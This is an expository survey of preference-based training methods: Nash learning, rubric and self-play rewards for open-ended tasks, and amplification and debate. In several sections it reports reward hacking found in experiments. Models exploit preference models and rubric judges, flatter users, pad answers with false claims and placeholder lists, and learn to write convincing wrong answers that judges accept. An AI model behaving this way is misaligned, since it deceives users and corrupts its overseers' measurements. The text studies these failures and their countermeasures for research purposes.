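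Simple learning rules can circle the equilibrium in this way, as they did in Row and Column's game, and a developer who relied on their average would have to store and mix many past versions of a large model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that getting the final version to settle requires careful, conservative updates. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy settles under Nash-MD when the policy is stored as a table. After T updates, its divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound is loose when the penalty τ is small. With the settings of their experiments, τ = 0.008 and 10,000 updates, it is 12.5, while the divergence between the 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 equilibrium and an equal mixture is 0.09.

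### The summarisation experiments

A language model has far too many possible answers for a table, so in practice the program samples. The current model writes one answer, y, and a second policy writes another, y′. Training makes y more likely if

P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y)/μ(y))

is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second policy is again a mixture of the current model and the starting model. The starting model's weight in it, β, can be anything from 0, which is ordinary self-play, to 1, which means always competing against the starting model.

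Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model matched the human choice in about 78% of test comparisons, and the reward model in about 76%. They then trained each assistant for 10,000 steps and used a much larger language model, PaLM 2, to compare every two assistants on 2,000 pairs of summaries.

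| Training method | Preferred to the starting model | Preferred to the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| **RLHF** | 99.0% | – |
| **Self-play (β = 0)** | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| **Nash-MD, β = 0.125** | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| **Nash-MD, β = 0.375** | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| **Nash-MD, β = 0.625** | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| **Starting model as opponent (β = 1)** | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The version with β = 1 trained only to beat the starting model, yet it beat that model less often than the other versions did. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited quirks in how the preference model judged that one opponent ("preference hacking"). BRBot had a similar weakness in Diplomacy.

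The 59.8% result is encouraging, but Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that their method is superior. The two methods learned from different models of people's preferences, and the final judge was a language model. The experiment also provides little evidence about cycles, because the version with β = 0.125 beat every other model in the comparison and a single ranking would also have put it first.

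### Later algorithms

Much of the later research concerns how quickly and reliably training reaches the equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, EGPO, takes a trial step before each real update. It computes how the policy would change against the current opponent, then returns to the starting policy and updates it against the policy from the trial step. This reduces circling. In the game with penalties, EGPO's error shrinks by a constant factor with each update, whereas the error in Nash-MD's guarantee shrinks only in proportion to 1/T after T updates. If the win rates are noisy estimates, the noise limits EGPO's final accuracy but doesn't slow convergence. Zhou and colleagues also report that EGPO won more pairwise comparisons than earlier methods after the same number of passes through the data.

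The penalties still move the equilibrium, as they did when answer A went from 17% to 28%. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that a related method without penalties reaches the equilibrium of the original game, provided that some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability. The A, B, C example meets this condition, but a real assistant could hardly do so, because nearly all the word strings it might produce are nonsense.

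Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, applied the contest to image generators. They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on people's choices between pairs of images and reported better results than earlier preference-based methods.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) changes the preference model by separating the part of people's preferences that fits a ranking from the part that is circular. For the three answers, the ranking part puts A and C level, each 10 points ahead of B. The circular part, which is exactly what Bradley–Terry missed, has A beat B, B beat C and C beat A by 20 points each. Added together, the two parts give the original margins of 30, 10 and 20.

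### What the contest's value measures

The two players in the contest have the same options, so its value is always 1/2, whether the possible answers to a prompt are all excellent or all false. A Go player can use the value of a position to judge that position, but the value of this contest contains no information about the prompt or its answers. Training provides only a policy that judges prefer at least as often as any policy it is compared with.

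Even the idea of a stronger player can become unclear. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write that in a game with cycles "we want agents to increase in strength, but against whom is unclear". Training against only the latest version can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. They therefore trained a growing population of programs instead of looking for a single best one. This approach greatly outperformed self-play in two games about dividing limited resources. The minimax value is still correct in such games, but it doesn't rank the individual strategies.

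A win also means only that a judge preferred the answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the probability of choosing an answer as

1 / (1 + exp(−[η + βΔ])),

where Δ is how much better the answer would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the judge pays to the difference, and η covers superficial advantages such as format. Suppose one of two medical answers contains a dangerous but subtle mistake, so that Δ is 3 in favour of the correct one. If β is 1 and η is 0, 95% of judges choose it. If β is 0.05, only 54% do, and a reward model will conclude that the answers are almost equally good. By Xing's bound, at least 145 such comparisons are necessary to tell which answer is better with an error rate of 5%. If the mistaken answer is also more fluent, making η −0.5, then 59% of judges prefer it. More comparisons would only make the wrong conclusion more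 certain.

Xing notes that Nash learning has this problem too. A preference model may perfectly predict the judges' choices, including cyclic ones, but not which answer they would prefer if they had noticed everything that matters.

### When training pushes too hard

A learned score can stop tracking people's preferences once an assistant has trained on it for long enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. The gold score first rose with the square root of the assistant's divergence from its starting model, so doubling the gain took four times the divergence. As the divergence grew further, the gold score fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the learned score can keep rising throughout, so it recommends checking the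 finished system with fresh human judgments.

Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, and reports that it can appear before the first pass through the training data is complete. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the typical symptoms are repetitive, wordy or exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike. Munos and colleagues hoped that working directly with preferences might avoid such exploits, but their preference model is also a learned approximation, and their β = 1 experiment suggests that an assistant can exploit it too.

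Flattery is a different problem, because the judges may actually prefer it. Suppose 55% of judges prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken opinion to one that corrects it, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. With the penalties from the summarisation experiments, fully optimised RLHF (τ = 0.05) would give the agreeable answer 98% of the time, and the Nash policy (τ = 0.008) would give it 99.8% of the time. Both methods turn a small majority into a near-certainty, even if the reward model or preference model is perfectly accurate.

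It is less certain that this explains why real assistants flatter users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that some kinds of flattery can increase after RLHF, but that the evidence is mostly observational and doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm. Its remedy is to keep the model from agreeing with users more than it did before training, while otherwise staying as close as possible to the trained policy. A developer must therefore decide in advance that more agreement is bad, which the comparisons alone would never show.

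### People who disagree

Both methods combine many people's judgments, but by different rules. RLHF with Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their total wins in pairwise comparisons, as a Borda count does. Nash learning matches what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows the difference with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of its comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model scores red highest, although three of the five people like blue best. In the contest, blue beats each of the other colours 60% of the time, so the equilibrium always gives blue.

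*Jackpot!* describes the choice of red as counterintuitive, but red has the advantage that nobody ranks it last. Two people rank blue last, and they would get it every time if it were chosen. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this tendency to favor broadly acceptable options as a general feature of Borda-like rules and suggests that it could be one reason why assistants sound like "the safe average".

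The same paper warns that near-copies can change a Borda winner, which is harder to defend. Suppose we add a second shade of blue, which everyone ranks just below the first. Blue now wins 11 comparisons and red 9, so the reward model switches to blue, though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The contest gives blue with or without the second shade. This matters in practice because an assistant can easily produce dozens of near-identical answers to a prompt.

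A reward model can do worse than a Borda count if it scores answers by a limited set of features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* summarises a proof that a linear reward model of this kind can rank one answer above another that every judge prefers. In partial defence of Bradley–Terry, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy showed this year that giving some comparisons more weight in the loss can make the model respect both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities.

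Defenders of Nash learning argue that it treats disagreement more fairly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent between the other pairs. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium gives answers 1 and 2 each 34% of the time and answer 3 the remaining 32%. A language model fully optimized against a reward model always gives answer 1, and it would switch to always giving answer 2 if the first type became slightly more common than the others.

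That comparison leaves out RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model. With τ = 0.05 and equal starting probabilities, RLHF would give the three answers about 43%, 25% and 33% of the time, rather than always giving the same one.

Nash learning doesn't always preserve variety either. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that the equilibrium mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others, assuming no exact ties. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but 53%, 52% and 51% of people prefer a fourth answer to each of them. The equilibrium always gives the fourth, even though 47% to 49% of people prefer the other answer in each comparison. So the variety comes from cycles in people's preferences, not from disagreement alone.

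The best argument for Nash learning may be a guarantee about average satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) assumes that each user has a personal Bradley–Terry score for every answer. It then divides the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve by what a training method achieves in the worst case, so a lower ratio is better. The ratio grows with how sharply people's choices reflect their scores. For Nash learning it is about half that sharpness, which is the best any method can guarantee. For RLHF it is at least about twice as large, and with a limit on drift it can grow exponentially or without bound, depending on which pairs people compared. A worst-case result doesn't show that RLHF does badly for typical users. The measure also considers only what users want, so a user who wants flattery counts as satisfied when the assistant supplies it.

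### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can match every majority preference only if there are no Condorcet cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For three answers, they find that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that the probability of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows, but this proof assumes that people draw their rankings independently at random and that no answer is more than a fixed number of times as attractive as another. Real answers range from excellent to useless, and people largely agree about the extremes. A cycle also does little harm if it involves only answers that an assistant would rarely give.

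Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, suggest that the effect is small. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 models and found that 4.2% of the variation in their win rates could not be explained by any ranking score. The share expected from chance was 2.5%, and chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Giving every model a single score lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise. The excess over chance was largest for coding questions, where judging an answer may take more attention.

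In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found a clearer fault in Bradley–Terry. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the versions' scores implied, probably because judges focus on the few details in which similar answers differ. This matters to a laboratory measuring how much a new version has improved, but correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

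AI judges may produce cycles more often than people do. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports intransitive choices in 10.8% of its tests of one small model, Llama 3 8B. Replacing human judges with such a model could introduce cycles that aren't in users' own preferences.

Defenders of Nash learning can also reply that it can be useful even when preferences contain no cycles. Munos and colleagues give an example in which Bradley–Terry describes people's choices perfectly. Judges prefer answer 2 to answer 1 in 90% of comparisons, answer 2 to answer 3 in 82%, and answer 3 to answer 1 in 67%. Suppose a constraint forces the assistant to give answer 1 twice as often as answer 2. Giving answer 1 two thirds of the time and answer 2 the rest earns the highest average score, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving answer 3. Yet judges prefer answer 3 to this mixture 50.5% of the time. A penalty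 for drift can act as such a constraint, so maximizing the score and maximizing the chance of winning can favor different answers even when everyone's preferences fit a ranking, though here answer 3's chance of winning is only half a percentage point above even.

The Arena votes can't show how often cycles matter for an assistant, because they compare whole models and combine many prompts and judges. Combining them can create cycles that no single prompt has, or hide cycles that occur on only a few. A direct test would need many people to compare the same set of answers to the same prompt, but an ordinary training set has only a few judgments for each pair.

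## Open-ended tasks for language models: rubrics and constructed contests

A computer can check every step of a formal proof or run a program against a set of tests. A language model trained on such tasks gets results as definite as a win in Go, and its developers can easily produce millions of them. No program can check whether a story is moving or whether a summary leaves out the main point.

Self-play for language models has therefore mostly been limited to tasks that a program can check. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the research in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found little work on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. In a common design, one copy of a model invents maths problems and another copy solves them. R-Zero, which uses this design, treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one. That makes sense when the answer is a number, but a model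 asked for ten stories will write ten different ones, so there is no most common answer to use.

When a task has no win or lose result, reward models learn from human comparisons instead, which are slow to collect. Several methods from 2026 try to avoid these comparisons, mostly without help from a stronger model.

### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a judge, human or model, scores an answer. Suppose someone asks how to treat a small burn on their hand, and the judge has this rubric:

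| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Says to cool the burn under running water** | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| **Names at least two signs that call for a doctor** | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Says to cover the burn with a clean dressing** | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| **Mentions pain relief** | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 9/10 = 0.9 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. The second answer covers all four points, but it also recommends spreading butter on the burn, which holds in the heat and can cause an infection. It gets the higher score despite being the worse answer because none of the criteria concern harmful advice.

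The developer could add "recommends butter" with a weight of −5. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that gives 5 points to answers that avoid such a fault. The first answer then scores (9 + 5)/15 = 0.93 and the second 10/15 = 0.67. But the next answer may recommend toothpaste, which the new criterion doesn't cover. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing everything that could be wrong with an answer, and real rubrics reflect this. In a sample of almost 13,000 criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something.

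Even so, a rubric helps a judge that would otherwise go by its general impression. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. Every model chose the better answer more often when it had a rubric. GPT-5.1 improved from 54% to 75%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 36%, which is worse than guessing, to 75%. However, none of the answers in this test came from a model trained against the rubric, and such training teaches a model to exploit it.

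### Rubrics that a model writes for itself

Writing a separate rubric for every task is a lot of work. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, leave it to the model in training, which also invents the tasks. Three copies of the same model have different roles:

1. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task, such as a long question or a request for a plan.
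2. The Judge, which stays fixed throughout training, rejects tasks that are vague or have nothing to do with the article. It then writes a rubric based on the article.
3. The Solver attempts the task several times. It can't see the article, so it has to search for the information. The Judge grades each attempt.
4. The Challenger's reward depends on the Solver's average score. It is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so an average of 0.7 earns 0.6.
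5. The Solver trains on tasks with an average between 0.2 and 0.8. Its reward is mainly the rubric score, with a reduction for long answers.

The Challenger and the Solver take turns training. For each, the training algorithm compares several attempts and makes the above-average ones more likely.

In Go, self-play always provides an opponent of the right strength, but here the Challenger has to keep the tasks at the right difficulty. When Kwan and colleagues stopped training the Challenger after the first round, the Solver's average rubric score rose to 0.71 by the third round because the tasks had become too easy. Over those two rounds, the Solver gained only 0.8 points on the test benchmarks, compared with 3.4 when the Challenger kept learning.

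They tested SCOPE on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison models trained on about 9,000 curated prompts, with rubrics from stronger models. These are the average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | SCOPE | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| **OLMo-3-7B** | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

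A language model was the judge in both training and these tests, though the tests used a different one, GPT-5.4 mini. SCOPE's gains of between 7.8 and 13.8 points on seven sets of short factual questions are firmer evidence, because the model grading them only had to compare each response with a known answer.

Much of the gain seems to come from better searching. Scores rose by 11.1 points on research and scholarly questions but only 3.0 on general requests for help. The models also had to learn the search format in the first round, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.5 of its 10.4 points in that round.

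Rubric quality mattered more than grading quality. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter grader with a 4- or 32-billion-parameter one changed the average by at most 0.7 points. Having a 4-billion-parameter model write the rubrics lowered it by 2.8 points, because its rubrics often left out specific facts from the article, so any answer on the right topic could pass.

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) also bases its rubrics on existing text. Its method, POP, uses medical articles for health questions, book descriptions for creative writing and web pages for general instructions. The model reads a passage and writes a question with a reference answer. It then writes 32 answers without access to the passage, and a rubric of up to five criteria with access to it. Where a criterion has a correct answer, the model copies it from the passage.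 It grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion and takes the weighted average.

POP keeps only the best and the worst of the 32 answers. It trains on the pair with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. If their lengths differ by more than 100 words, POP discards the pair so that the model doesn't simply learn to write longer answers.

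Using only the best- and worst-ranked answers makes up for unreliable grades. The model's ranking of all the answers had a correlation of only 0.34 with a ranking by GPT-4o mini, a stronger model. But GPT-4o mini agreed with it about which of the two extreme answers was better in 85% of cases. Without the passage they agreed in 82% of cases, so the passage added little. The model also exaggerated the difference, scoring its best answers 1.28 points above its worst, whereas the gap was 0.41 points in GPT-4o mini's grading.

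POP improved both versions of Qwen-2.5-7B on all four tests:

| Test | Base model, before | Base model, after | Instruction-tuned, before | Instruction-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Health questions** | 26.7 | 29.6 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| **Creative writing** | 42.3 | 44.3 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| **General requests (ArenaHard)** | 12.3 | 16.2 | 50.1 | 53.8 |
| **Exact instructions (IFEval)** | 31.8 | 36.7 | 70.3 | 72.3 |

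GPT-4.1 mini judged the first three, so here too a language model did the grading in training and in most of the evaluation. The gains in creative writing are less than twice their standard errors. A program grades IFEval, for instance by checking whether an answer stays within 100 words. POP's gain of 4.9 points on the base model is therefore reliable, but simply training that model to imitate its own reference answers scored slightly higher, at 37.5.

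### Using a hint instead of a judge

G-Zero has no judge in training. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, train one model, the Proposer, to write a question together with a hint. A second model, the Generator, answers the question without the hint. G-Zero then calculates how much less likely the Generator would have been to write that answer if it had seen the hint:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token | question) − log P(token | question, hint)].

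Tokens are words or parts of words. If the hint lowers the probability of every token from 0.50 to 0.475, δ is about 0.05, a typical value in G-Zero's training data.

The Proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. A large δ should mean that the question was hard and that the hint contained information the Generator lacked. The Generator then answers each question with and without the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer when given only the question. G-Zero uses only pairs whose δ is in the lower half, because hints with a high δ are more likely to reveal the solution.

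The weakness of δ is that it measures how far the hint moves the Generator from its first answer, even if the new answer is worse. A false claim in the hint can change the answer as much as a useful fact. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of G-Zero, but the guarantee's strength depends on hinted answers usually being better than unhinted ones.

After two rounds, the average score on seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Zero lowered both averages. A program can check six of the measures, which are four versions of IFEval and two sets of competition maths problems. The seventh, AlpacaEval, tests open-ended chat, with another language model, Qwen3-235B, as the judge. On this test, Llama rose from 24.12 to 27.86, while Qwen fell from 8.94 to 8.47.

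G-Zero's best-supported gains are on tests with checkable answers, even though maths and code made up less than a fifth of its training pairs. On one of the maths sets, Qwen's score rose from 7.2 to 12.4. The evidence that G-Zero improves open-ended answers comes from only one model on one test, judged by a language model.

### Finding the odd one out

Another approach turns an open-ended task into a game with a definite result. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, based their method, SpyRL, on a party game called Who Is the Spy? For summarisation, a round goes like this:

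1. The program picks a long report and secretly makes one of five players the spy. All five are copies of the same model.
2. Four players, the civilians, receive the whole report. The spy receives a copy with a continuous 20% blanked out.
3. Every player writes a summary.
4. The players read all five summaries, and each votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
5. The program checks the votes against its record of who the spy was. Each correct vote earns 1 point.

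The votes also determine the reward for writing the summaries. If the spy gets m votes and the civilians average c votes each, the spy's reward is −β(m − c). A civilian with k votes gets

β(m − c)/4 − λ(k − c),

where β and λ set the strength of the two terms. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and one unlucky civilian gets two. The civilians' average is then 0.5. The spy's reward is −2.5, the unlucky civilian's is 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875, and the other three each get 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125. The total is zero, as it always is in this game. With five players, though, a fixed total does not provide the minimax guarantee of a two-player game.

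The players' identities are certain, but the method also relies on bad summaries attracting votes. Wang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o rank the players' texts in 100 games of summarisation and 100 of story writing. On average, players who received more votes had written worse texts. A player can also avoid votes by writing what the others write, so the game might discourage an unusual but excellent story. However, both GPT-4o and human readers rated the trained model's stories as more novel than the untrained model's.

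SpyRL has the most useful human evaluation among these methods. Ten PhD students ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts from two collections. The table shows how often GPT-4o and the students preferred SpyRL's story overall. All the models started from Qwen3-4B.

| SpyRL against | WritingPrompts, GPT-4o | WritingPrompts, people | WritingBench, GPT-4o | WritingBench, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
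| **Untrained model** | 81.3% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 85.0% |
| **R-Zero** | 78.9% | 78.5% | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| **Absolute Zero** | 75.6% | 74.0% | 71.1% | 72.0% |

The close agreement makes it unlikely that SpyRL merely learned to write stories that GPT-4o ranks highly. Each student judged 40 prompts, so only one person ranked the stories for each prompt, but 400 prompts are enough to establish such large differences. However, the competition was weak, because R-Zero and Absolute Zero, which practises on coding problems, were designed for tasks that a program can check.

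Comparing SpyRL with a model trained on rubric scores is a harder test. SpyRL won 59.3% and 56.2% of these comparisons on the two collections when Qwen3.5-27B had provided the rubric scores, but 48.9% and 48.2% when GPT-4o had. In the second case, GPT-4o judged both training and evaluation, which may have favoured the rubric-trained model. No humans evaluated this comparison. SpyRL did not need GPT-4o's grading, which cost roughly $900.

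For summaries, Wang and colleagues also used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches a reference summary. SpyRL raised the score from 30.2 to 36.7 on government reports. ROUGE-L doesn't rely on a model to grade the summaries, but a good summary can score low if its wording differs from the reference.

The gains depend on which version of the game a model trains on. A model trained on the summarisation game also wrote better stories, winning 59.1% of comparisons with the untrained model. After training on a maths version of the game, it won only 40.9%, so practice in catching spies does not by itself improve a model's writing.

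### Splitting a long task into checkable parts

Some tasks are hard to check only because nobody has written tests for them. An instruction to an AI agent, such as "split last night's dinner bill with my flatmates", may involve several apps and dozens of steps. Creating the tasks and tests for AppWorld, a set of simulated apps used to evaluate such agents, took five months of human work. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play to generate both the tasks and the tests.

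One model, the proposer, explores the simulated apps, chooses a task and carries it out. As it works, it marks subtasks, such as finding a bill, and the program saves the state of the apps at each one and at the end. A second model, the solver, starts from the same initial state with only the task description. If its final state matches the proposer's saved final state, it scores 1. Otherwise its score is the share of subtasks it completed, so completing three out of four gives 0.75.

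Partial credit matters because training compares several attempts at the same task. If they all score zero, the solver has nothing to learn from. If the solver succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. With partial credit, a failed attempt that completed three subtasks still scores higher than one that completed none.

The results on household tasks (ALFWorld) and science experiments (ScienceWorld) are for a model with 4 billion parameters, and the AppWorld results are for one with 30 billion. In Self-Challenging, an earlier self-play method, a fixed model writes the tasks and the programs that check them.

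| Tasks completed | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| **Self-Challenging** | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| **Explorer-Zero** | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| **Training on human-made tasks** | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| **Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks** | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

These are the most reliable gains of the five methods because no language model acted as a judge in training or testing. Marking subtasks and rewarding partial progress accounted for about 14 of the 59.7 points on AppWorld and 18 of the 42.9 on ScienceWorld.

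Explorer-Zero can do this because a program can compare two states of an app. In the household tasks, the program even accepts any apple in place of the one the proposer moved. Nobody could compare two short stories this way, since a good story needn't match the saved one at any point. The comparison checks whether the agent did the task, but Liu and colleagues note that it doesn't check whether the task was safe or appropriate.

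### How models exploit rubrics and judges

In the burn example, the judge correctly applied an incomplete rubric. A judge can also misapply a good rubric, for example by accepting "see a doctor if it looks bad" when the rubric requires two signs that call for a doctor. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both problems by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. They compared the training judge's decisions with those of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

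With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the reward rose steeply while the score from the three stronger models soon levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that GPT-4o mini judged the model to have newly satisfied. The share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run and from 63% to 75% in the science run. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

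Both judges made similar mistakes. In about a third of them, the criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit to an answer that included only some. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point.

Incomplete rubrics remained a problem even with a better judge. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. Training had taught the model to put more into its answers, including more false claims. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85,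 relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

No people judged these answers. But the stronger models' decisions on individual criteria agreed with those of medical and science experts about as well as human graders usually agree with each other. All three also detected the same decline in quality.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge and regularly tested it on a separate set of health questions. The score GPT-4o mini gave its answers to these questions rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell. In a similar run on science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit.

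SCOPE had the same problem without its penalty for long answers. Qwen3-8B learned to spend less of its limited space on reasoning and more on the visible answer, and its average score fell to 32.8, below the 37.7 it started with. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models also learn to flatter the user and praise their own answers.

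Such tricks can work on the tests as well as on the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models with judges that reason before they decide. The models scored well by producing adversarial outputs, which also did well on Arena-Hard, one of the benchmarks on which POP reported gains. A higher Arena-Hard score from a single model judge is therefore weak evidence of better answers, though this doesn't show that POP's model used such tricks.

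### Countermeasures

To counter this, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at every training step, but always keep at least three. With the burn rubric, one criterion would be left out at each step. When that is pain relief, both answers score 9/9, so the worse one has no advantage on that step. A stock sentence that satisfies one criterion therefore earns less reward over training. But no subset of the criteria penalises the butter, because the rubric doesn't mention it.

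Over the last third of training, the stronger judge's average score on the health questions was 30.1% with this method and 28.2% without it. In science, the averages were 57.4% and 50.4%. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with the method, compared with 21.5 points without it. Stopping ordinary training when the science score peaked at 67.5% would have worked better than continuing with or without the method, so regular checks by a stronger judge may be the most valuable precaution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, but a developer needs it only occasionally.

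Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without a stronger judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubrics' criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three stronger models' score. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show that peak. However, the gap can't reveal faults that the rubrics don't cover.

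*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, and could be combined with either method. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking* introduces a testbed in which researchers give a judge known biases to see when a model begins to exploit them. It also introduces a tool for detecting signs of this exploitation in the training data.

Adding more judges may help less than expected. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models by self-play against a judge without access to the correct answers, and secretly compared the models' answers with the correct ones. The models learned to write convincing wrong answers. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of them, and training directly against the panel didn't solve the problem either. The paper attributes the failure to showing the judge an answer, which leads it to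 assess whether that answer is plausible. A "de-anchored" reward that avoids this kept the rate of accepted wrong answers at zero. The researchers could measure that rate only because their questions had correct answers, which tasks like story writing don't have.

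## Amplification and debate: two alignment proposals modelled on AlphaGo Zero

Suppose a city asks an AI system which of two designs for a public transport network is better. The answer runs to hundreds of pages, too many for one person to check, and it would take about ten years to see how the chosen network turned out. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale". A developer could still train the system on which reports people prefer, but it would then learn to write reports that people like, whether or not they recommend the better network.

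In 2018, researchers at OpenAI published two proposals, both modelled on AlphaGo Zero, for training AI systems on tasks with no win or lose result. In iterated amplification, a model learns from a slower but better version of itself, with no winner or loser. In debate, two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, who picks a winner.

### Learning from a person with many assistants

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, suggested replacing AlphaGo Zero's tree search, whose choices the network learns to predict, with a person who can consult the model many times. If H is the person and X the model, one round goes like this:

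1. H receives a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of X answer the smaller questions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give H's final answer directly, without the intermediate steps.

The first three steps are the amplification, and the fourth is often called distillation. At the start X answers at random, so H has to ignore it, and X learns to answer only the simple questions that H can answer alone. In the next round H can rely on X for those and answer slightly harder ones.

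For the transport question, H might ask how the two designs compare on usefulness, cost and risk. Say the choice is between trams and buses, and the copies of X reply:

| Question from H | Answer from X |
|---|---|
| **How much more time would trams save passengers?** | 3 million hours a year |
| **How much more would trams cost?** | £40 million a year |
| **Does either design carry a serious risk?** | No |

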